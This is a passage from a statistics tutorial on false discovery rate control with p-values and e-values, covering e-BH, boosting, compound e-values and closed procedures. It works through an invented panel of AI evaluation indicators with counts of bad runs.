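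Results from one-sided tests like the panel's should vary even more, because a shared shift affects them directly. Suppose the harmless indicators have pairwise correlations of 0.1 from a shared judge, and each should pass a given threshold 1% of the time. Then 1.7% of them pass when the judge is one standard deviation more severe than usual, and 0.27% pass when the judge is one standard deviation more lenient. With two-sided tests, 0.98% pass in either case, because the extra extreme values on one side almost exactly replace those lost on the other.

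With thousands of tests, researchers can estimate how inflated the noise was in their data. Sun did this with cashr, a method that fits the shape of the correlated noise. On the 1,000 artificial data sets, its estimates had a correlation of 0.96 with the true FDPs but tended to be too high. On a well-known leukaemia data set with 7,128 genes, BH at 0.10 makes 1,579 discoveries, and cashr estimates that 54% of them are false.

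Twenty indicators are far too few to estimate the shape of the noise, so the developer must rely on general limits. If the FDR is at most 0.10, half or more of the flags can be false in at most one panel in five, since more such panels would push the average proportion of false flags above 0.10. For Gaussian tests, Wei's inequality gives a stronger limit at a lower nominal level. With one-sided tests at a nominal level of 0.0038, half or more of the flags are false in at most about 4% of panels.

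## E-values and the e-BH procedure

BY controls the false discovery rate under arbitrary dependence by running BH at a lower level. The e-BH procedure gives the same guarantee at the full level, but it requires e-values instead of p-values. An e-value for a null hypothesis is a nonnegative number whose expected value is at most 1 whenever the null is true. Large values are evidence against the null. According to *Hypothesis Testing with E-values* (Ramdas and Wang, 2024), the name dates from 2020, although the oldest examples, likelihood ratios, have been in use for about a century.

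### A fair bet against the null

Ramdas and Wang explain e-values through betting. A sceptic who doubts the null pays one dollar for a contract that will pay $E$ dollars after the data are collected. If the null is true, the contract pays at most one dollar on average, so anyone who believes the null should be willing to sell it at that price. A sceptic who ends up with 100 dollars was either very lucky or right to doubt the null.

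Markov's inequality limits how often a large payoff occurs under the null. For any $c > 0$, the payoff $E$ is at least $c$ times the indicator $\mathbf{1}\{E \ge c\}$. Taking expected values under the null gives $\Pr(E \ge c) \le 1/c$. An e-value of 20 or more therefore occurs at most 5% of the time when nothing is wrong, and $1/E$ is a valid p-value.

For an indicator on the invented panel, the sceptic can bet on each of the 100 runs in turn, staking everything each time. A bad run multiplies the stake by 0.05/0.01 = 5, and a clean run multiplies it by 0.95/0.99, or about 0.96. At a true rate of exactly 1% the bet is fair, because

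$$0.01 \times 5 + 0.99 \times \frac{0.95}{0.99} = 0.05 + 0.95 = 1.$$

After $x$ bad runs and $100-x$ clean ones, the original dollar has become

$$E(x) = 5^{x}\left(\frac{0.95}{0.99}\right)^{100-x}.$$

Each e-value is a likelihood ratio, the probability of the observed runs at a true rate of 5% divided by their probability at 1%. For counts from 7 down to 0, the e-values are 1,687, 324, 62.1, 11.9, 2.29, 0.44, 0.084 and 0.016.

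The null also allows rates below 1%, and the e-value has to be valid for those too. At a true rate of $\theta$, each run multiplies the e-value on average by $5\theta + 0.96(1-\theta)$, which is 1 at $\theta = 0.01$ and less than 1 at any lower rate. Because the runs are independent, the expected e-value after 100 of them is this factor raised to the power of 100. At a true rate of 0.5%, it is 0.13. Ramdas and Wang prove the same result for every family of distributions in which the likelihood ratio increases with the test statistic.

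The 5% in the formula is a design choice. Betting on any other rate above 1% would also give a valid e-value, but the bet would grow more slowly if the true rate were 5%. Ramdas and Wang measure this growth by the expected logarithm of the e-value, which they call e-power. The average payoff would be a poor guide. At a true rate of 5%, it is about $3.2 million, nearly all of it from rare panels with very high counts, while the typical count of 5 pays $62.

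### The e-BH rule on the panel

Wang and Ramdas (2021), in *False discovery rate control with e-values*, introduced e-BH as the counterpart of BH. Let $e_{[k]}$ be the $k$-th largest of the $m$ e-values. Find

$$k^* = \max\left\{k : e_{[k]} \ge \frac{m}{\alpha k}\right\}$$

and flag the indicators with the $k^*$ largest e-values, or nothing if no $k$ qualifies. With 20 indicators and α = 0.10, the bar at rank $k$ is $200/k$.

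| Rank $k$ | Bad runs | e-value | Bar $200/k$ | At or above the bar? | e-value converted from the p-value, $0.5/\sqrt{p}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 1,687 | 200 | yes | 59 |
| 2 | 6 | 324 | 100 | yes | 22 |
| 3 | 5 | 62.1 | 66.7 | no | 8.5 |
| 4 | 4 | 11.9 | 50 | no | 3.7 |
| 5 | 4 | 11.9 | 40 | no | 3.7 |
| 6 | 4 | 11.9 | 33.3 | no | 3.7 |
| 7 | 3 | 2.29 | 28.6 | no | 1.8 |
| 8 | 3 | 2.29 | 25 | no | 1.8 |

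The lower-ranked indicators also miss their thresholds, which are never below 10, because their e-values are below 1. So e-BH flags two indicators, one fewer than Bonferroni, Holm or BY. The indicator with 5 bad runs narrowly misses its threshold.

Betting on a different rate would not have raised the payoff enough. The payoff for 5 bad runs in 100 is highest when the sceptic bets on a rate of 5%, so no bet of this form can pay more than 62.1. For 4 bad runs, the highest possible payoff, from betting on 4%, is 13.3, which is also too low.

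### Why dependence does no harm

The proof takes three lines. If e-BH flags $R$ indicators, each of them has an e-value of at least $m/(\alpha R)$, which is the same as $1/R \le \alpha E_i/m$. Whenever anything fires,

$$\text{FDP} \;=\; \sum_{\text{true nulls } i} \frac{\mathbf{1}\{i \text{ is flagged}\}}{R} \;\le\; \sum_{\text{true nulls } i} \mathbf{1}\{i \text{ is flagged}\}\,\frac{\alpha E_i}{m} \;\le\; \sum_{\text{true nulls } i} \frac{\alpha E_i}{m}.$$

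If nothing fires, the FDP is 0 and the bound holds anyway. Taking expected values then gives

$$\text{FDR} \;\le\; \frac{\alpha}{m}\sum_{\text{true nulls } i}\mathbb{E}(E_i) \;\le\; \frac{m_0\,\alpha}{m} \;=\; \pi_0\,\alpha.$$

The first line holds in every run of the panel, whatever the e-values are. The second uses only the fact that the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, which is true under any dependence among the e-values.

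The same argument fails for BH at the second step, when we take expectations. BH flags an indicator only if its p-value is at most $\alpha R/m$, so $1/R \le \alpha/(mP_i)$, and the FDP is at most the sum of $\alpha/(mP_i)$ over the true nulls. But the expected value of $1/P_i$ is infinite when $P_i$ is uniform, so the bound is useless. For the panel's whole-number counts, the expected value is finite but still about 97 at a true rate of 1%.

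In the betting story, a contract that costs one dollar and pays $1/r$ dollars if the p-value is at most $r$ is a fair bet for any fixed $r$. The number $1/p$ is what the sceptic would have won with the best possible $r$, chosen after seeing the p-value, and a dollar would be too low a price for that contract. BH's threshold also depends on the data. An e-value remains valid with such a threshold because $c\,\mathbf{1}\{E \ge c\}$ is at most $E$ for every $c$ at once, so it doesn't matter how the data determine $c$.

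This leaves an apparent paradox. The e-BH procedure is exactly BH applied to the numbers $1/e$, these are valid p-values, and BH can exceed its level when p-values depend on one another in unfavourable ways. The explanation is that p-values of the form $1/e$ are too conservative to produce the bad cases. In Guo and Rao's worst case, each true null's p-value lands on each of BH's $m$ steps with probability $\alpha/m$. If $1/E$ did that, $E$ would be at least $m/(\alpha n)$ whenever $1/E$ landed on step $n$, and its expected value would be at least

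$$\sum_{n=1}^{m} \frac{\alpha}{m}\cdot\frac{m}{\alpha n} = H_m,$$

which is 3.60 for 20 indicators. An e-value may average at most 1, so this case cannot arise.

The protection reduces power. On the panel, $1/e$ for 5 bad runs is 0.016, almost five times the binomial p-value of 0.0034, and for 7 bad runs it is more than eight times the p-value. BY loses power because it lowers the thresholds, while e-BH loses power because it starts from larger p-values.

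Without more information about the e-values, the bound $\pi_0\alpha$ cannot be improved. Suppose all 20 nulls are true and the indicators share one e-value, which is 10 with probability 0.10 and otherwise 0. When it is 10, it meets the threshold at rank 20 and all 20 indicators fire, so the FDR is exactly 0.10. Wang and Ramdas also prove that applying the same increasing transformation to every e-value cannot give a more powerful rule with the same guarantee. Closed e-BH can still flag more indicators because it does not work by transforming the e-values in this way.

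### Lists chosen after seeing the data

The proof requires only that every e-value on the flagged list be at least $m/(\alpha R)$, where $R$ is the length of the list. Any list with this property has an FDR of at most $\pi_0\alpha$, even if somebody chose it by looking at the results. Wang and Ramdas call such lists self-consistent.

This helps the biosecurity team that reads only the weapons flags, because BH's guarantee covers the whole list but not the weapons flags alone. With e-values, the team can choose its own list of indicators and keep the guarantee, as long as $R$ counts only the flags on that list. A single weapons indicator then needs an e-value of at least 200, and two need at least 100 each, however many coding indicators fire.

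This freedom weakens the guarantee for p-values, even independent ones. Wang and Ramdas cite Su's bound of $\alpha(1+\ln(1/\alpha))$ for self-consistent lists, which is 0.33 at a nominal level of 0.10.

### Converting p-values into e-values

A developer who has only p-values can convert them with a calibrator, a decreasing function $f$ for which

$$\int_0^1 f(p)\,dp \le 1.$$

If $P$ is uniform under the null, this integral is the expected value of $f(P)$, so $f(P)$ is an e-value. If $P$ tends to be larger than a uniform number, $f(P)$ tends to be smaller and is still an e-value. A common choice is $f(p) = 0.5/\sqrt{p}$, which integrates to 1 over $[0, 1]$.

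The last column of the table gives the panel's e-values under this conversion, and e-BH flags none of the indicators. Even the indicator with 7 bad runs has an e-value of 59, below the threshold of 200. An indicator would need 9 bad runs to fire alone under this conversion, compared with 6 for the likelihood ratio and 5 for Bonferroni.

The loss arises because the calibrator spreads weight over all p-values, including large ones that will never lead to a flag, while the likelihood ratio concentrates it on the counts that a 5% rate would produce. Converting a p-value to an e-value and back loses even more. In an example from Ramdas and Wang, the calibrator $1/\sqrt{p}-1$ turns a p-value of 0.01 into an e-value of 9, and taking the reciprocal gives a p-value of 0.11. So e-BH is worth using mainly when the developer can build e-values directly from the data.

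A calibrator designed for e-BH does better. Wang proves BY's guarantee by writing BY as e-BH with a step-shaped calibrator. On the panel, a p-value on the $j$-th step receives an e-value of $200/j$, which equals e-BH's threshold at rank $j$. The three indicators with the most bad runs then have e-values of 200, 200 and 66.7, and all three fire.

### Boosting

The same idea can improve e-values that the developer has already built. e-BH uses only which bars an e-value reaches, so an e-value of 1,687 has no more effect than one of 200, and 62.1 has no more effect than 50, the next bar down. The proof therefore still holds if we round each e-value down to the nearest bar, or to 0 if it is below the lowest bar, which is 10. If the null distribution is known, the developer can calculate the average of the rounded e-value and see how much of the permitted average of 1 is unused.

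At a true rate of 1%, the chances of 6 or more, exactly 5 and exactly 4 bad runs are 0.00053, 0.0029 and 0.0149. The average rounded e-value is

$$200 \times 0.00053 + 50 \times 0.0029 + 11.8 \times 0.0149 \approx 0.43,$$

so more than half of the allowance is unused. Wang and Ramdas's boosting step multiplies the e-values by the largest factor that keeps this average at or below 1. Here a factor of 3.2 works. It raises the e-value for 5 bad runs to 199, which rounds down to 100, and the one for 4 bad runs to 38.2, which rounds down to 33.3. The average becomes

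$$200 \times 0.00053 + 100 \times 0.0029 + 33.3 \times 0.0149 \approx 0.89.$$

At a factor of 3.22, the e-value for 5 bad runs would reach 200 and push the average above 1.

With boosting, e-BH flags six indicators instead of two, because the sixth-largest e-value, 38.2, is above the threshold of 33.3 for that rank. BH flags the same six, but e-BH controls the false discovery rate under arbitrary dependence. Both boosting and the earlier choice of 0.068 as a level for BH rely on the fact that only a few counts can lead to a flag.

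The gain depends on knowing the null distribution. The developer has to fix the factor before seeing the counts and check it for every rate the null allows. On the panel, a rate of 1% is the worst case, since lower rates make high counts rarer. The boosted numbers are no longer e-values, because they can average up to 3.2 under the null, so a developer who wants to combine the e-values with later evidence should keep the originals.

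Boosting factors vary widely in Wang and Ramdas's examples. For e-values of the form $0.5/\sqrt{p}$, a factor of $\sqrt{2/\alpha}$, or about 4.5 at α = 0.10, is always safe. For a normal test with an effect of three standard deviations and α = 0.05, the factor is only 1.37 under arbitrary dependence but 7.88 under PRDS. On the panel, PRDS would allow a factor of about 5.6, but this would add no further flags.

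### When the runs depend on one another

These guarantees hold under any dependence between indicators, but the likelihood ratio assumes runs within each indicator are independent. With e-values, the developer can choose how much independence to assume.

At one extreme, the developer assumes nothing about how the runs depend on each other. For nonnegative measurements whose mean is at most $\mu$ under the null, Ramdas and Wang point out that the sample average divided by $\mu$ is an e-value under any dependence. With 100 runs and a tolerated rate of 1%, this e-value is the number of bad runs, which averages at most 1 under the null. It is very weak, since seven bad runs give an e-value of only 7 and the lowest threshold on the panel is 10.

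As an intermediate case, suppose the 100 runs consist of 20 variants with five repeats each, and only the variants are independent. An average of e-values is an e-value under any dependence, and a product of independent e-values is also an e-value. The developer can therefore average the payoffs of 5 or 0.96 within each variant and multiply the averages across variants. If the seven bad runs come from seven different variants, the e-value is about 32, compared with 1,687 when all runs are independent. If five of them come from one variant and two from another, the e-value is about 6.

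Wang and Ramdas argue that e-values are typically more robust than p-values when a model is slightly wrong, because they depend only on an average, not a whole distribution. This is true of the simple count, but much less so of the likelihood ratio. For the harmless indicator whose rate is 0.5% in half of all test sessions and 1.5% in the other half, the count still averages 1, but the likelihood ratio averages 3.8 because it grows so fast in the 1.5% sessions.

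If the e-value for every true null has a mean of at most $1+\epsilon$, the proof gives an FDR of at most $\alpha(1+\epsilon)$. With 20 indicators like this one, the bound is 0.38 instead of 0.10. Wang and Ramdas know of no comparably simple result for BH.

### Compound e-values

The last step of the e-BH proof needs only the sum of the expected values over the true nulls to be at most $m$, and some of the individual averages may exceed 1. Numbers that satisfy

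$$\sum_{\text{true nulls } i}\mathbb{E}(E_i) \le m$$

are called compound e-values, and e-BH controls the FDR with them under arbitrary dependence. BH has no such tolerance for p-values that are valid only on average, as Barber and Samworth found.

Ignatiadis, Wang and Ramdas (2024), in *Asymptotic and compound e-values*, prove that every procedure that controls the FDR is e-BH applied to some set of compound e-values. The proof is short. Take any procedure with an FDR of at most α, let $R$ be its number of flags, and define

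$$E_i = \frac{m}{\alpha}\cdot\frac{\mathbf{1}\{i \text{ is flagged}\}}{\max(R,1)}.$$

The right-hand side, summed over the true nulls, is $m/\alpha$ times the FDP. Its expected value, $m/\alpha$ times the FDR, is at most $m$. Each flagged indicator has an e-value of $m/(\alpha R)$, which is the e-BH threshold at rank $R$, so e-BH flags the same list. If BH flags six indicators on the panel, each has an e-value of 200/6 ≈ 33.3 and the others have e-values of 0.

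The construction gives a way to combine procedures, because averages of compound e-values are again compound e-values. If BH fails to control the FDR under the dependence in the data, however, the constructed numbers are not compound e-values, so the construction does not guarantee FDR control by itself.

E-values can combine the results of a procedure whose answer varies between runs. Suppose a judge model's scores vary from one reading to the next, so the developer has it score every transcript twice, runs BH on each set of scores, and averages each indicator's two resulting e-values. If both readings flag the same six indicators, each of the six averages 33.3 and all six fire. If the first reading flags six indicators and the second flags only three of them, those three average (33.3 + 66.7)/2 = 50, below the threshold of 66.7 at rank 3. The other three average 16.7, below the threshold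 of 33.3 at rank 6. No indicator fires, even though both readings flagged the same three.

In *A General Stability Approach to False Discovery Rate Control*, Sun, Cai and Zhong (2025) trace this loss of power to the first inequality in the e-BH proof, which holds with equality only if each true null's e-value is either 0 or exactly at the threshold. Averaging e-values produces values in between. They instead average the underlying test statistics and the number of flags, and use these averages to build one all-or-nothing e-value for each hypothesis. This recovers power in their simulations, but they prove only that the FDR approaches the target asymptotically, which gives little assurance with 20 indicators.

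*Tiny but uniform improvements of adaptive BH procedures via compound e-values* (2026) uses compound e-values to improve slightly on methods such as Storey's. Xu and colleagues replace the single set of compound e-values with an e-value for every possible set of true nulls, which leads to closed e-BH.

Follow-up tests are a more immediate use of e-values for a developer. Ignatiadis and colleagues show that a tester can select hypotheses after seeing the first results, collect new data on them alone, and multiply the old e-values by the new ones. The developer could give the indicator that narrowly missed firing another 20 runs. One bad run in those 20 would multiply its e-value of 62.1 by 2.28, giving 142, and the indicator would fire. If all 20 were clean, the e-value would fall to 27. A binomial p-value for the pooled 120 runs would not be valid here, because the first result prompted the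 extra runs.

### How e-BH performs in simulations

Wang and Ramdas compared the procedures on one-sided normal tests. True nulls had a mean of 0, and real effects had a mean three standard deviations from 0. The e-values were likelihood ratios for exactly that effect size. The table shows the average number of flags at α = 0.10 over 1,000 simulated data sets.

| Tests | Real effects | Correlation | BH | BY | e-BH | Boosted e-BH, arbitrary dependence |
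|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 200 | none | 177.3 | 101.1 | 97.5 | 109.4 |
| 1,000 | 200 | 0.5 between all pairs | 180.0 | 96.6 | 91.9 | 103.1 |
| 1,000 | 200 | −0.5 between neighbours | 177.2 | 101.3 | 97.6 | 109.8 |
| 20,000 | 10,000 | none | 9,567 | 5,956 | 6,426 | 6,811 |
| 20,000 | 1,000 | none | 681.3 | 254.1 | 224.8 | 271.0 |

BH flagged far more than the others in every row, and its average FDP stayed below 10%, even with the negative correlations that violate PRDS. In the first row, its average FDP was 8.0%, compared with 1.0% to 1.4% for the three procedures that allow arbitrary dependence. Of those three, boosted e-BH flagged about 7% to 14% more than BY. The difference was largest with 20,000 tests and many real effects, because BY's correction grows with the number of tests and e-BH has no such correction.

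When real effects are rare and the level is strict, the order reverses. With 1,000 real effects among 20,000 tests and α = 0.02, BY flags 103.1 tests on average, boosted e-BH 51.4 and plain e-BH 16.4. The design also favours e-values somewhat, because it relies on knowing the size of the real effects, which a developer rarely knows in advance.

A second simulation is closer to monitoring, since the amount of data depends on the results. It has 500 investments in a fixed order, about a quarter of them profitable. The investigator tries each one up to 50 times but moves on as soon as the procedure makes a new discovery. This stopping rule makes the tests dependent even if the investments are independent, so BH is not guaranteed to control the false discovery rate. At α = 0.05, e-BH found 73.2 profitable investments on average, BY 70.4 and BH 75.3. With at most 10 tries each, the figures were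 47.3, 38.4 and 48.7. The p-values were reciprocals of the e-values, so using them gave BY no extra precision to offset its correction.

Wang and Ramdas also applied e-BH and BY to 496 cryptocurrencies traded in January 2015 to find which had a positive expected monthly return over the next six and a half years. Each e-value was the final wealth of an investor who started with one dollar. When the investor kept half the money in the coin, e-BH at level 0.10 selected 60 coins and BY selected 25. When the investor bought and held, e-BH selected 13 and BY selected 18. The true expected returns are unknown, so these counts show only how much the investment strategy affects the number of coins selected.

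### When p-values remain the better choice

If the developer can justify PRDS and has accurate p-values, BH is the natural choice, and Wang and Ramdas do not expect e-BH to outperform it. If the developer cannot justify PRDS but expects only a few strong dangers, Holm is hard to outperform. On the panel, it flags one more indicator than plain e-BH.

P-values are also the better choice when they are all the developer has, because converting them to e-values with an ordinary calibrator loses so much power. An outside evaluator who receives a table of p-values without the underlying counts should use Holm or BY. If the p-values are inverted e-values, however, the evaluator should ask for the e-values or invert the p-values back, because BY's correction for dependence is unnecessary for them.

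## Stronger versions of the three procedures through e-closure

Plain e-BH did not flag the indicator with 5 bad runs because its e-value of 62.1 was just below the threshold of 66.7. A general construction called e-closure flags it using the same e-values and remains valid under arbitrary dependence. E-closure also strengthens BY and BH. It extends closed testing, an older method for controlling the family-wise error rate.

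### Closed testing with three indicators

In closed testing, which Marcus, Peritz and Gabriel introduced in 1976, an indicator fires only if the developer can reject every group of nulls that contains its own. For example, suppose indicators A, B and C have 5, 3 and 2 bad runs in 100, with p-values of 0.0034, 0.079 and 0.264. Their nulls form seven groups. For each group, the developer applies Bonferroni's global test to the claim that all its nulls are true. At α = 0.10, the test rejects this claim if the smallest p-value in the group, multiplied by the group's size, is at most 0.10.

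| Group | Smallest p-value × size | Rejected? |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.010 | yes |
| A, B | 0.007 | yes |
| A, C | 0.007 | yes |
| B, C | 0.158 | no |
| A | 0.0034 | yes |
| B | 0.079 | yes |
| C | 0.264 | no |

A fires because the test rejects all four groups that contain it. B does not fire, even though its own p-value is below 0.10, because the test does not reject the group of B and C, and those two may be exactly the harmless ones.

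The true nulls, whichever they are, form one of the groups, and the test of that group wrongly rejects it with probability at most α. A true null can be flagged only if that group is rejected, so the chance of any false flag is at most α. Closed testing with Bonferroni tests is Holm's procedure. Xu and colleagues note that every method that controls the FWER is a special case of closed testing.

### The e-closure principle

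A yes-or-no test of each group suits the FWER, but the FDR depends on the share of false flags, so Xu and colleagues replace each test with an e-value. Every subset $S$ of the panel gets a nonnegative number $e_S$ whose expected value is at most 1 if $S$ is the set of true nulls. The developer may report a list of flags $R$ if

$$e_S \;\ge\; \frac{\text{FDP}_S(R)}{\alpha} \quad\text{for every } S, \qquad \text{where}\quad \text{FDP}_S(R) = \frac{|R\cap S|}{\max(|R|,1)}.$$

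Here $\text{FDP}_S(R)$ is the share of flags on the list that would be false if the nulls in $S$ were the true ones. The developer needs more evidence against a subset when more of the flags would be false under it.

The e-closure principle states that a procedure controls the FDR at α if and only if its lists always meet this condition for some collection of such e-values. For the first direction, let $N$ be the set of true nulls. Nobody knows which subset $N$ is, but the condition covers all of them, so every list that meets it has $\text{FDP}_N(R) \le \alpha e_N$. Therefore

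$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{R}\,\text{FDP}_N(R)\Big] \;\le\; \alpha\,\mathbb{E}(e_N) \;\le\; \alpha,$$

where the maximum is over all lists that meet the condition.

Conversely, for any procedure with an FDR of at most α that outputs a list $R$, we can define $e_S = \text{FDP}_S(R)/\alpha$ for every $S$. Then $R$ meets the condition with equality. The expected value of $e_N$ is FDR/α, which is at most 1, so these are valid e-values.

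The e-values from the second half of the proof only reproduce the procedure they came from. Flagging more indicators requires larger but still valid e-values for the subsets. Xu and colleagues found such e-values for e-BH and BY.

### Closed e-BH

Because averages of e-values are again e-values, closed e-BH uses the average over each subset,

$$e_S = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i\in S} E_i,$$

and reports the longest list that meets the condition.

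Xu, Fischer and Ramdas (2025), in *Bringing closure to FDR control*, give an example small enough to check by hand, with e-values of 60, 39 and 11 and α = 0.05. To flag all three, each e-value must be at least 20/3 = 6.7, each average of two at least 13.3, and the average of all three at least 20. The lowest values are 11, 25 and 36.7, so all three fire. The bars for e-BH are 60, 30 and 20, so it flags two. (The paper counts only one, but 39 is above the second bar.)

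On the panel, we can test the list of the three indicators with 7, 6 and 5 bad runs. Twenty indicators have more than a million subsets, but we only need to check 3 × 18 = 54 of them, one for each combination of flagged and unflagged counts. These counts determine a subset's bar, and for given counts the average is lowest when the subset contains the smallest e-values of each kind. The table gives the tightest subset for each number of flagged indicators.

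| Flagged indicators in the subset | Unflagged indicators in the subset | Average e-value | Bar at α = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 bad runs | the 14 quietest | 4.57 | 3.33 |
| 6 and 5 bad runs | all 17 | 22.5 | 6.67 |
| 7, 6 and 5 bad runs | all 17 | 105.7 | 10 |

Every average is above its bar, so closed e-BH flags three indicators, while e-BH flags two. It can't flag a fourth because an indicator with 4 bad runs, taken together with the 12 quietest indicators, gives an average of 1.06. That is below the bars of 2.5 for a list of four and 1.67 for a list of six.

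Closed e-BH never flags fewer indicators than e-BH. If e-BH flags a list $R$, each e-value on it is at least $m/(\alpha|R|)$, so for any subset

$$e_S \;\ge\; \frac{|R\cap S|}{|S|}\cdot\frac{m}{\alpha|R|} \;\ge\; \frac{|R\cap S|}{\alpha|R|} = \frac{\text{FDP}_S(R)}{\alpha}.$$

The first step ignores all unflagged indicators and the amount by which any flagged e-value exceeds its bar. The second step replaces $|S|$ with $m$, which wastes evidence when $S$ is small. On the panel, avoiding these losses lowers the e-value that the third indicator needs from 66.7 to 43.6.

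The gain can be much larger. On the cryptocurrency returns from the previous section, Xu and colleagues make 62 discoveries with closed e-BH and 42 with e-BH at α = 0.05 when the investor keeps half the money in the coin. With buy and hold at α = 0.20, they make 68 and 18. Part of the gain comes from using the whole error allowance, since the FDR of e-BH is at most $\pi_0\alpha$, while that of closed e-BH is only guaranteed to be at most α.

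Sun and Wang (2026), in *Admissibility and Complete Classes for False Discovery Rate Control with E-values*, prove that for arbitrary e-values and levels below 1/2, no other valid procedure based on e-values alone flags everything closed e-BH flags and sometimes more. A weighted average can still do better on particular panels, and they suggest choosing the weights from separate information, such as a pilot test. Their result does not cover procedures that start from p-values or assume independent e-values.

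On the panel, closed e-BH only matches the number of indicators Holm flags, and Holm has the stronger guarantee. Boosted e-BH already flags six. Applying closed e-BH to the boosted and rounded e-values flags no more, because an indicator with 3 bad runs then has an e-value of 0.

### Closed BY

One could simply apply closed e-BH to the e-values that BY's step-shaped calibrator produces. Xu and colleagues go further and adapt the calibrator to each subset. In place of the panel's harmonic number, 3.60, closed BY uses the one for the size of the subset, which is 2.28 for a subset of five. The e-value of a subset $S$ with $s$ members is

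$$e_S = \sum_{i\in S}\frac{\mathbf{1}\{H_s P_i\le\alpha\}}{\alpha\,\lceil s H_s P_i/\alpha\rceil},$$

where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number, and to 1 if the p-value is 0. Closed BY controls the FDR under arbitrary dependence and never flags fewer indicators than BY.

In a data set with 4,289 hypotheses, BY makes 225 discoveries at α = 0.10 and closed BY makes 275. Applying closed e-BH to BY's converted values gives 270. In the heart attack trial, with 15 hypotheses, the count rises from three to five at α = 0.10 but stays at three at α = 0.05.

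It also still flags three indicators on the panel. To flag the indicators with 4 bad runs as well, the developer would need enough evidence against the subset containing one such indicator and the 14 quietest. That subset's e-value is about 1, below the threshold of 1.67.

### Closed BH

Xu and colleagues also tried to improve BH, but the e-values they constructed only reproduced it. Goeman (2026), in *A Uniform Improvement of the Benjamini-Hochberg Procedure via e-Closure*, found a construction that works. For a subset $S$ of size $s$, it uses

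$$e_S = \frac{\text{share of } S \text{ with p-values at or below } a_s}{a_s}.$$

For a fixed threshold $a_s$ this is an e-value. Goeman instead lets the data choose the threshold, which in general would break the guarantee that the expected value is at most 1. Under PRDS the guarantee still holds, because the threshold never falls when p-values get smaller.

BH guarantees a false discovery rate of at most $\pi_0\alpha$, and closed BH uses the gap between this bound and α. When some p-values are much smaller than BH requires, closed BH raises the thresholds for larger p-values. On the panel, it raises the threshold for a seventh flag from 0.035 to 0.0375. The seventh-smallest p-value is 0.079, so closed BH flags the same six indicators as BH.

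The table shows the number of discoveries at α = 0.10 in four data sets that both papers use.

| Hypotheses | BY | Closed BY | BH | Closed BH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 (heart attack trial) | 3 | 5 | 9 | 9 |
| 34 | 8 | 11 | 12 | 15 |
| 4,289 | 225 | 275 | 1,139 | 1,214 |
| 4,919 | 779 | 866 | 1,728 | 1,856 |

Closed BH gains most when many nulls are false. When few indicators fire, it does no better than minimally adaptive BH, an earlier method that reruns BH at the slightly higher level $\alpha m/(m-1)$ whenever BH flags anything. Goeman proves that the two methods agree whenever the earlier one flags fewer than $\sqrt{m}$ hypotheses, which means 31 or fewer when $m = 1{,}000$.

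In these data, the choice of dependence assumption affects the number of discoveries far more than closure does. With 4,289 hypotheses, BH yields about four times as many discoveries as closed BY, but the developer can use BH only if they can justify assuming positive dependence.

Closed BH controls the FDR at level α whenever $e_N$, the e-value for the set of true nulls, has an expected value of at most 1, which is a weaker condition than PRDS. If the expected value is at most some larger number γ, the FDR is at most γα. Goeman simulated 200 correlated normal tests, including two-sided ones, for which PRDS fails. The largest γ was below 1.1, which limits the FDR to 0.055 at a nominal level of 0.05, and the simulated FDR stayed below 0.05. These results are encouraging, but all the correlations were positive and equal, so they provide little evidence about indicators where one tends to fall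 as another rises.

### What the developer may choose after seeing the results

As with e-BH, the developer may choose among the valid lists after seeing the results, because the proof of e-closure bounds the largest false discovery proportion among all of them. On the panel, e-BH permits the first three of these lists, and closed e-BH adds the fourth:

- the indicator with 7 bad runs
- the indicator with 6 bad runs
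- both of these
- these two and the indicator with 5 bad runs

If investigators have time for only two indicators, the developer can cut the list to the top two. But if the indicator with 5 bad runs is the only weapons indicator among the three, a biosecurity team can't report it alone, because the subset that averages 4.57 would then have to average at least 10.

The developer can also switch to a stricter error rate. A list with one flag has an FDP of either 0 or 1. If we collect every indicator that qualifies as a list on its own, the largest FDP among those lists is 1 if any of the flags is false and 0 otherwise. Its expected value is therefore the probability of at least one false flag. This is at most α, so the collection controls the FWER at α. On the panel, the collection contains the indicators with 7 and 6 bad runs. The developer can report these two with FWER control at 0.10 and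 all three with FDR control at 0.10. When the length of the list is hard to predict, Xu and colleagues suggest reporting the FDR list if it is long and the FWER list if it is short.

The developer can even choose the level after seeing the results, provided the e-values don't depend on it. Likelihood ratios meet this condition, but boosted e-values depend on the level, and closed BY uses a calibrator whose level must be fixed in advance. The three flags on the panel remain valid down to a level of 0.073, so the developer could report that level instead of 0.10. Reporting all six indicators with 4 or more bad runs would require a level of 0.202.

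A level chosen this way has a different meaning. If $\hat\alpha$ is the reported level, the guarantee is

$$\mathbb{E}\left(\frac{\text{FDP}}{\hat\alpha}\right) \le 1.$$

This guarantee averages over all panels, whatever level each one leads the developer to report. Among the panels reported at 0.073, the average proportion of flags that are false can exceed 7.3%. The same caution applies to switching between error rates.

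Closed BH offers almost none of this freedom, because its valid lists all have the same length and differ only in which indicators with similar p-values they include. A developer who runs closed BH can't fall back on the shorter BH list afterwards.

### Using logical links between nulls

A developer who compares every pair of four models tests six nulls, each stating that two models have the same rate. If models A and B have equal rates, and so do B and C, then A and C must as well. Only 14 of the 63 nonempty subsets of nulls can therefore be the exact set of true nulls, and the developer may skip the other 49.

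Xu and colleagues give an example with e-values of 40 for A against B, 10 for A against C, 10 for A against D and 0 for the other three comparisons. At α = 0.10, closed e-BH flags only A against B if it checks every subset of the nulls, but it flags all three comparisons with A if it skips subsets that could not be the full set of true nulls. Skipping them helps with the pairwise comparisons for which PRDS fails. It does not help with the panel of 20, because any combination of the panel's nulls could be true.

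### Conditional calibration and randomization

Conditional calibration uses knowledge of the e-values' joint distribution to gain power. Lee and Ren (2024), in *Boosting e-BH via conditional calibration*, compute a separate boosting factor for each e-value and then run e-BH on the boosted values, which never produces fewer flags than running it on the originals. For each null, the method needs a sufficient statistic, a summary of the data that, once fixed, determines the joint distribution of all the e-values. The developer can then simulate new e-values from that distribution to find how much the original can be increased without exceeding its share of the permitted error.

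Ordinary boosting needs only each e-value's own distribution. The panel's developer knows that distribution when the true rate is 1%, but doesn't know how a shared judge links the 20 counts, so conditional calibration is not available. Sun and colleagues note that the sufficient statistics and simulation method can be hard to derive even for widely used statistical procedures. Fithian and Lei's improvement of BH has a similar limitation because, according to Goeman, it needs the precise form of the dependence, which PRDS doesn't supply.

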